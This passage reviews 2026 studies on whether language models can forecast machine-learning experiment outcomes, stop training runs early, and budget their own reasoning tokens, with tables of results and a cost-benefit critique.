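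That condition is easy to meet for a training run that lasts a week. It is less certain for the runs in this study, which lasted at most 15 minutes, while the forecasters used their highest reasoning setting. More reasoning raised Opus 5.5's R² from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest, but the paper doesn't compare the price of the extra reasoning with the price of a run. The study also ran each idea only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining error was noise.

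### How much error no forecaster could remove

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, estimated this noise. *TasteVal* is a set of machine-learning research problems in which one AI system proposes experiments and another carries them out. The forecasting test used 1,173 experiments from four of the problems. Each forecaster saw earlier experiments from a project with their scores, plus a description of the next experiment, and predicted its score.

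They divided each error by the typical change between consecutive scores earlier in the project, so an error of 1 is as large as that typical change. They capped the result at 2. They also repeated 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds to see how much the scores varied by chance.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
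| Halfway between the last score and the noise limit | 0.41 |
| Lowest error that noise allows | at least 0.211 |

The best language models had reached about the halfway point. Measured from the stronger baseline, which repeats the best score so far, they had closed about 43% of the gap. The limit may be too low, because the repetitions covered noise from training and scoring but not from different ways of writing the code. Some of what looks like poor forecasting may therefore be unavoidable.

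Jaffe and Sherburn argue that a researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. This is true when the forecast is accurate enough to settle the decision, but they didn't test how many experiments the forecasts could have replaced. An average error doesn't show that number either, because a useful forecaster only has to be right about the experiments it would cancel.

### Stopping training runs early

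A forecaster can watch the beginning of a run instead of relying only on its description. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on 682 real training runs. The forecaster saw the first 20% of each run, along with its settings, description and code, and predicted the rest. The forecaster's skill is 1 minus the ratio of its error to the error of repeating the last value seen, so 0 means no improvement over repeating that value and 1 means a perfect forecast.

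| Kind of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning, where error falls smoothly | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Reinforcement learning, with noisy rewards | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs posted by the public, with sparse records | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth curves, the language models barely beat a method that uses no information about the experiment. A cheaper conventional statistical model, trained on past runs, also matched them on 129 later runs, scoring 0.76 against 0.74 for the best language models. Spending more on each forecast achieved little. When the researchers let the models write code, fit curves and search the literature, each forecast cost 2 to 18 times as much as a single answer, and skill never changed by more than 0.11. Showing one model the complete curves of three related runs, however, cut its error by 39%.

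The researchers also replayed ten groups of pretraining runs to see how much compute the forecasts could have saved. In each group, they followed every run for the first 20% of its budget and finished only the most promising one. For a group of ten, the first stage uses as much compute as two full runs and finishing one adds 0.8, for a total of 2.8 full runs instead of 10. When they used forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to choose which run to finish, the gap between its final result and the best in the group was within 1% of the group's range of results.

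A simple alternative to forecasting is a fixed rule that finishes whichever runs are ahead at the 20% mark. To do as well as the forecasts, this rule had to finish a quarter of the runs in one collection and half in the other. Compared with the rule, the forecasts saved 33.5% and 42.6% of the training budget. They saved about two thirds compared with finishing every run, but the fixed rule would have achieved much of that saving too. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the forecasts saved nothing compared with the rule. These figures count the training that the forecasts were based on, but not the compute used to make the forecasts.

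The forecasts were most useful when the early curves alone couldn't predict later results. The researchers trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that took effect only after the observed first 20% of training. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each identified the better run in all 36 pairs, while picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right in 46% of pairs. A black-box model of the curve couldn't have done this, because only the description contained the necessary information.

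Forecast skill was only weakly related to savings. An error that affects every run in a group equally lowers the skill score but doesn't change the runs' order, so the same run is chosen. The forecasts were also poor at identifying runs that would fail. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, nearly every method detected fewer than half of the failures. The exception was a threshold on a quantity that had been used to help define some of those failures.

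### Can a language model ration its own reasoning?

The original question also arises on a small scale when a language model reasons before answering, because each further step takes computing time and may not improve the answer. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata and co-authors proposed training models with a reward based on the value of computation, so that extra reasoning has to improve the answer enough to justify the computing time it takes.

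In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict how long its reasoning would be before it began. The model was given three mathematics problems with one shared token limit. Before each problem, it either chose to skip it or predicted whether it would need fewer than 256 tokens, between 256 and 512, or more. In the final stage of training, the model earned a point only if both its answer and its length prediction were correct. The researchers also trained a version that made no predictions and was rewarded only for correct answers.

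| Problem order and token limit | Untrained | Trained to predict length | Trained without predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | 0.60 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Harder problems early, 1,024 tokens | 0.49 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| Mixed order, 512 tokens | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Harder problems early, 512 tokens | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The scores are correct answers out of three. Most of the improvement came from training under a shared limit, with or without predictions. Predicting the length of the reasoning raised scores when tokens were scarce and slightly lowered them when tokens were less scarce. The predictions matched the actual length category 87% to 92% of the time, partly because the model controls how long it reasons and can make a prediction come true.

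Models without such training ration their effort badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (August 2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a point value beside each question and one token limit for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. On the 20-question exams, the effort spent on a question had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its point value. In one set of ten-question exams, about a third of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even when each question had its own very large token limit.

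Telling the models to plan made them attempt more questions but not choose better ones. Fan and colleagues also compared the models' own rationing with a fixed rule that solved each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. The models' rationing scored 2.6 points higher on average with five questions, but with twenty, all seven models did better with equal shares, by an average of 5 points. Part of that gap may arise because questions solved separately can't interfere with one another. The tests left out the strongest closed models of 2026.

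Letting a model think longer whenever it seems uncertain is a common shortcut that can make its results worse, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*. They measured uncertainty by how widely a model spreads its probabilities over the next token, and checked whether extra computation improved the result. On a fact-checking task, high uncertainty was associated with more benefit for Llama 3.1 (a correlation of 0.43) but less benefit for Phi-3.5 (−0.16). On a programming task, the correlation was 0.32 for Qwen3 and −0.25 for Llama 3.1. In tasks where the signal was strong, a rule that used it in the wrong direction lowered the success rate by 23 to 37 percentage points and did worse than using no extra computation.

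They explain this by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. A model may have several workable options, in which case trying them out helps it choose. Or it may lack the information it needs, in which case more computation only builds on a bad starting point. Extra computation can therefore make results worse, even ignoring the time it takes, as it did for the reasoner with the wrong prior. Li and colleagues use experiments to learn whether uncertainty means extra computation will help or harm, instead of assuming the answer. At randomly chosen steps, their program follows both the model's first choice and the choice it makes after extra computation, and records which leads to the better result. They then fit a simple rule to these records to determine when to compute more. The experiments also take computing time and must be repeated for each combination of model and task.

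### Counting the whole bill

One test in *TasteVal* comes close to measuring what prediction costs and saves overall. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments. The model then often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment, and conditions for abandoning it. It needed about 28% less experimental computing to reach the same score, though the uncertainty range included zero saving. The total cost per project rose by 53%.

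The sceptic is right that prediction cost more than it saved in these small experiments. At the paper's price of $2.50 an hour, the full 40 hours of experiments cost $100, so a 28% saving is worth about $28, while the extra thinking cost well over $100. If the saving is real and stays at 28% for larger experiments, it would cover the cost of the thinking once an hour of experiment cost about five times as much, so the sceptic may well be wrong about large experiments.

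A proper comparison would give several teams the same list of candidate runs and the same total compute budget. One team would run as many candidates as the budget allowed. Another would follow a fixed rule, such as finishing whichever candidate leads 20% of the way through. The others would use simple or elaborate forecasts, and their budgets would have to cover the forecasts, any partial runs they watched, and a share of the compute used to train the predictor. If training takes as much compute as 50 runs and each forecast saves a tenth of a run, the predictor has to make 500 forecasts to break even. The researchers would then retest each team's final choice on fresh data and compare the results.

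Researchers should repeat the comparison with runs costing a few dollars and runs costing many thousands, because the answer will probably depend on the cost of a run. They would also need to complete a random sample of the runs that forecasters rejected, to estimate how many of those were good.
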